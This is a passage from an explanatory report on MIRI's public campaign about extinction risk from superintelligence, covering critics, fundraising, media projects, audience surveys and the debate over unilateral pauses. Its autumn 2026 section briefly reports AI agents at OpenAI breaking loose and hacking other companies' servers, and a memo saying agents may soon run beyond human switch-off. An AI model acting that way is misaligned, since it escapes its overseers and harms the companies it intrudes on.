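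MacAskill pressed this point in his response. Bensinger had written that MIRI considers today's alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it would remain insufficient, even with extra time and help from AI. The comparison with the general shows that good behaviour in weak systems is no guarantee, but it can't show that further research is almost bound to fail. Bensinger's best argument for stopping doesn't depend on that claim. Like Scher and colleagues' case for a halt, it holds even if the risk is only 10%. Bensinger wrote that nobody would load their family onto a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

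Bensinger also misread MacAskill. He wrote that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen", that MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power, and that he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Shlegeris told Bensinger he had at first taken this description for "a ridiculous straw man". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also thought Bensinger had relied too much on one badly worded sentence, though Habryka himself disliked the review.

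Bensinger put a note at the top of his post saying he might have misunderstood, and apologised if so. In a conversation with Shlegeris, which he allowed to appear under the post, he admitted he had been overconfident. He said he should have asked MacAskill which of several positions he held instead of guessing. But he still thought MacAskill had been "cagey" about his views, had misrepresented MIRI repeatedly and would leave most readers with the same false impression.

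MacAskill then confirmed that Bensinger had misunderstood him on all three points and conceded that his own sentence about regulation was poorly worded. He put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 10%, wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down, and favoured trying many partial measures at once.

By then Bensinger had come to think that MacAskill probably agreed with most of what MIRI cares about, but this was too hopeful, since MacAskill wrote that he leaned towards thinking it mildly good to speed AI up at present, partly because society would wake up to the danger sooner. Shlegeris also answered that critics were entitled to respond to the claim the book had chosen to emphasise, near-certain extinction, even if weaker claims mattered more for policy. This seems fair, given how prominent that claim is in the title.

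MacAskill was unsure whether the authors' message did more good than harm. He described a potential donor, rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, who refused to fund any because they took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI and thought that would never happen. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was largely to blame. The story is one person's account of one conversation, and it predates the book, but it illustrates how blunt messages could cost other groups money.

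### Responses in Congress

MIRI wrote in its fundraising appeal that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It did not name them, and politicians have reasons to be polite to visitors, so this is weak evidence until some of them say so publicly or act on it.

Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026, according to MIRI's March 2026 newsletter. This was probably the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 14 January hearing, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), but the committee's notice does not mention the book. Sherman also cited the book in a UCLA commencement speech that June, telling graduates to "look at the title of the new bestseller". His office published the speech in *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement,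 Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026).

Sherman was already concerned about AI before the book came out. He warned UCLA's graduates about superhuman computers in 2005, and by his account he has pressed the issue ever since. He also summarized the argument loosely, telling the students that a self-aware AI would find humanity "annoying and threatening", whereas MIRI's case does not depend on self-awareness or annoyance.

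He has not adopted MIRI's remedy either. He said a pause was unlikely because people would object that China would go ahead anyway. He proposed funding research into what he calls a "small box on top of the big box", a device that would watch an AI for signs of ambition or a survival instinct and prevent them. Four days after the speech, he offered an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would have Congress declare that the government should work with AI companies on this kind of research. The declaration would not be binding, and the amendment does not ask anyone to stop building more capable AI.

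## What has the team done since the book, and does the approach work?

MIRI's communications staff spent 2025 on one large project, the book, and have spent 2026 on many smaller ones, including a daily news service and an advertising campaign. The danger from superintelligence gets far more public attention than it did a year ago. It is hard to say how much of the increase MIRI caused, because the biggest surge came in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers.

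### The plan for 2026

In its December 2025 hiring notice, MIRI promised a year of "ambitious experimentation". The team would try to put MIRI's ideas "in front of as many eyes as possible", while giving some priority to particular audiences. Duleba's 2024 strategy was narrower and put policymakers and their advisers first. MIRI hoped to hire two to eight people within three months, mostly for $80,000 to $160,000 a year, and invited any national media figure worth $500,000 to get in touch.

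The notice described an imaginary team meeting to show applicants what the work might be like. One person reports on a collaboration with a well-known YouTuber, a television writer's pitch to Netflix, and a newcomer who thinks a few thousand dollars would pay for a series of TikTok videos about common confusions. Another has worked with the research group Palisade to test half a dozen metaphors for one of these confusions and found the one that people grasp best. Because the meeting is imaginary, it is evidence only of what the team wanted to do.

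Staff wanted to help outside creators reach their existing audiences because, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, people seemed more receptive when they heard about the problem through channels they trusted. Staff would also work mostly on separate projects. They had published little in 2024 because they struggled to agree on wording. Working separately should let them publish faster, though with fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes.

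MIRI could afford to expand. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. In January an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to make up the shortfall, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The donations total about $16.3 million, more than twice what MIRI expected to spend in 2025, and roughly tripled its reserves.

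MacAskill had worried that blunt messages would put rich donors off AI safety altogether, but they evidently did not put off Moskovitz. But two donors gave almost four-fifths of the money, so the total is poor evidence of wide support. More than half of the fundraiser's donors were new, which is a better sign, although MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019.

### AI StopWatch

In May 2026, after a month of private testing, part of the team launched AI StopWatch, a news service on the publishing platform Substack. Howe wanted a site he could recommend to his mother, his congressional representative, and journalists who do not already follow AI insiders. The writers typically post two to five times a day, seven days a week. Each evening they compile the posts into a digest, which they also release as a ten-to-twenty-minute podcast. Howe said many people the team hopes to reach don't regularly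 read news or blogs but already listen to podcasts.

StopWatch also covers jobs, robots, privacy and "slop", or low-quality AI-generated material. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these subjects will become more willing to consider its views on extinction. The approach carries some risk for a team with strict rules about honest argument. Howe is happy to provide "ammunition" to people who want to stop the AI race for their own reasons, though he says the writers try to call out bad arguments and shoddy evidence. The site's tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", makes the writers' own view clear. Neither Howe nor MIRI's announcement gives subscriber numbers or any evidence that readers who come for news about jobs go on to worry about extinction.

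Howe started the service largely because he found news coverage of AI incoherent. He had been tracking that coverage since mid-January, and within six months he and his colleagues had put about 3,400 articles, videos and other items into a database. Anthropic's model Claude Opus lists up to four assumptions behind each item, such as that AI will take all the jobs or that it can only do what people ask. Once a week, Claude sorts the latest assumptions into groups and ranks them.

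In April someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail, and the suspect was worried about extinction. Howe saw a modest rise in items that shared the worry, soon followed by far more items that called it dangerous fearmongering or a cynical way to raise company valuations. If this pattern is real, a story that draws attention to extinction risk can also turn coverage against the people who warn about it, including MIRI.

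But Howe calls his method "crude" and tells readers not to rely too heavily on the charts. Claude does the labelling and the sorting, and Howe doesn't describe checking its work against human judgement. The charts track what the media publish, which may differ from what readers believe.

### Films, debates and other people's audiences

The team also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI that MIRI had no part in making, apart from interviews with two of its staff. In March 2026 the team asked supporters to help the film succeed in cinemas. The film-makers told MIRI that the film sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days and earned more in that time than the average documentary earns in its entire run. The team also wrote answers to common questions for filmgoers, partly to cover points it wished the film had explained in more detail. By June the film was streaming in the United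 States, and MIRI conceded that the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass". MIRI does not say how many people saw the film because of its request to supporters.

Soares kept giving talks and interviews. He was one of six panellists in a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended the evening by endorsing a treaty banning superintelligence. This is a rare case of a famous person publicly backing something close to what MIRI proposes just after hearing its argument. But Tyson had also heard the other panellists, and MIRI does not say what he thought beforehand.

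### The autumn of 2026

In their anniversary post about the book, Yudkowsky and colleagues recounted how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. In August, the incidents turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing to build AI that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

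MIRI wrote in its next newsletter that the "global conversation on AI has begun", after Coxon's resignation, the rogue AI incidents, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees. Staff used the attention to answer familiar objections. To address the worry that China would never agree to a halt, they updated a memo of Chinese statements in favour of cooperating on AI. In another memo, they argued that AI agents may soon be able to operate without human support, so nobody could simply switch them off.

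MIRI has also moved into grassroots campaigning, which Duleba had left to other groups in 2024. On its page for volunteers, MIRI asks people to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge.

In November it launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents a short film and a mock set of terms and conditions that AI companies have supposedly imposed on everyone. Visitors can reject the terms by adding their names. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) relayed a report that MIRI would also show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York.

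The same user doubted that the film would persuade newcomers, because it does not define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone. Viewers would learn only that extinction would be bad, which they already believe. Another reader answered that many people respond better to an emotional appeal followed by the arguments, and that many already distrust AI companies. Seth Herd, who had criticised MIRI's wording in 2024, thought any advertising was better than none, because a lack of it suggests that few people really care.

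The website has a more serious problem with one of its terms, which reads, "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." The first evidence beneath it is a 2023 statement, signed by more than 700 researchers and public figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability, and many signatories think extinction is unlikely, but a visitor could easily assume that they agree with MIRI. Under its own rules about honest argument, the team should say whose estimate "very likely" is.

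### Surveys and polls

The most direct measurement of MIRI's persuasiveness comes from a talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), he and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin reported what the audience thought before and after it. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Attendees answered anonymously:

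- How likely is AI to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded?
- How confident are you in that answer?
- Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war?

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. The average estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to 57%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though the size of that jump partly reflects how wide the ranges were. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and the other 54 did not change it. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

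People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These results are encouraging for a team that writes mainly for newcomers, but the groups are small. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual and that some may have felt pressure to give higher answers afterwards. The audience was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

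Kestin and Soares also did not ask whether people supported a halt. *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes Soares arguing for one at length and assuring the audience that they could keep chatbots and self-driving cars. Some of them left more worried, but the survey cannot show whether any left supporting the halt MIRI wants.

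National polls come closer to that question. In October 2025, a month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reported a US poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban and published the poll with a public statement calling for one. It is also easier to agree that superintelligence should wait than to accept measures in MIRI's draft treaty, such as inspectors and limits on research.

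Much of this concern predates the book. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Yudkowsky's TIME article had appeared by then, but so had ChatGPT and much other coverage of AI.

MIRI does not appear to have published an experiment that compares its blunt message with a milder one. It could tell one group that extinction is nearly certain and another that the risk is at least 10%, then ask both whether they support a halt. Until someone runs such a test, Duleba's belief that only the blunt message will persuade people remains a guess.

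### Who changed the conversation?

MIRI wrote in December 2025 that mainstream coverage of AI now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that its talks with policymakers were more productive than a year before. It added that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of its appeal, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations, and hoped for concrete answers. The request was fair, because MIRI's evidence was mostly its own impressions.

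Remarks the following spring were less encouraging. At Harvard in March, Soares said that people in Washington "still think that the issue is about job loss and the economy". In April, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the threat from AI and said there that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of it.

Events that summer and autumn probably did more than MIRI to change this. In September the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye". That month, world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations and during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). These talks are still far from the treaty MIRI wants.

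Other groups were also campaigning. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on superintelligence in much the same terms as MIRI. In November the Center for AI Safety led a statement criticising Anthropic for the risks it was taking. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the time Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described it in *AISN #86*. Any of these groups, or the news, could have led a politician to worry about extinction.

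MIRI may still have contributed indirectly, because the book gave reporters and politicians a short account of the danger before the incidents led them to look for one. This is plausible but would be very hard to measure.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In November 2026, people who already feared superintelligence argued over what to ask of the companies building it. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop even if their rivals carry on, and that the companies' employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes this definition and summarises Alexander's case against making SURA the main strategy.

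Like MIRI, Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, the world would depend on the most careful companies. He hopes they would stay ahead of their rivals, pause among themselves at the last moment, and use their lead to make superintelligence safe. If they stop early, they lose that lead. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's later comparison with Ukraine, in which he says that war is evil but that he would not ask a good country stuck in one to surrender unilaterally.

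Mowshowitz answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He accepted that a pause might fail and that people should prepare for this, which he called Alexander's strongest point. But he thought that public resignations obviously help raise the alarm, and that reasonable efforts to stop AI would probably help even if no global pause followed.

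In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving wrote that a company could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Vitalik Buterin, who had endorsed MIRI's book, objected to Alexander's fallback on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argued that it amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance, since in both cases a group that trusts itself builds the dangerous technology first.

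Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, where Stewart used to work, wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that involving the public is not very dangerous. Some of her peers treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that it would be reckless to wake. Grace also wrote that the harm from regulating AI too much would be tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

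None of these writers works for MIRI, and it is unclear whether any MIRI staff joined the dispute. MIRI's main demand is an agreement among governments, which Alexander also supports. But who is right depends partly on whether MIRI has estimated the danger correctly. If careful companies have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe, the world loses little when they give up their lead. If they have a fair chance, persuading only them to stop could make things worse unless governments reach an agreement.
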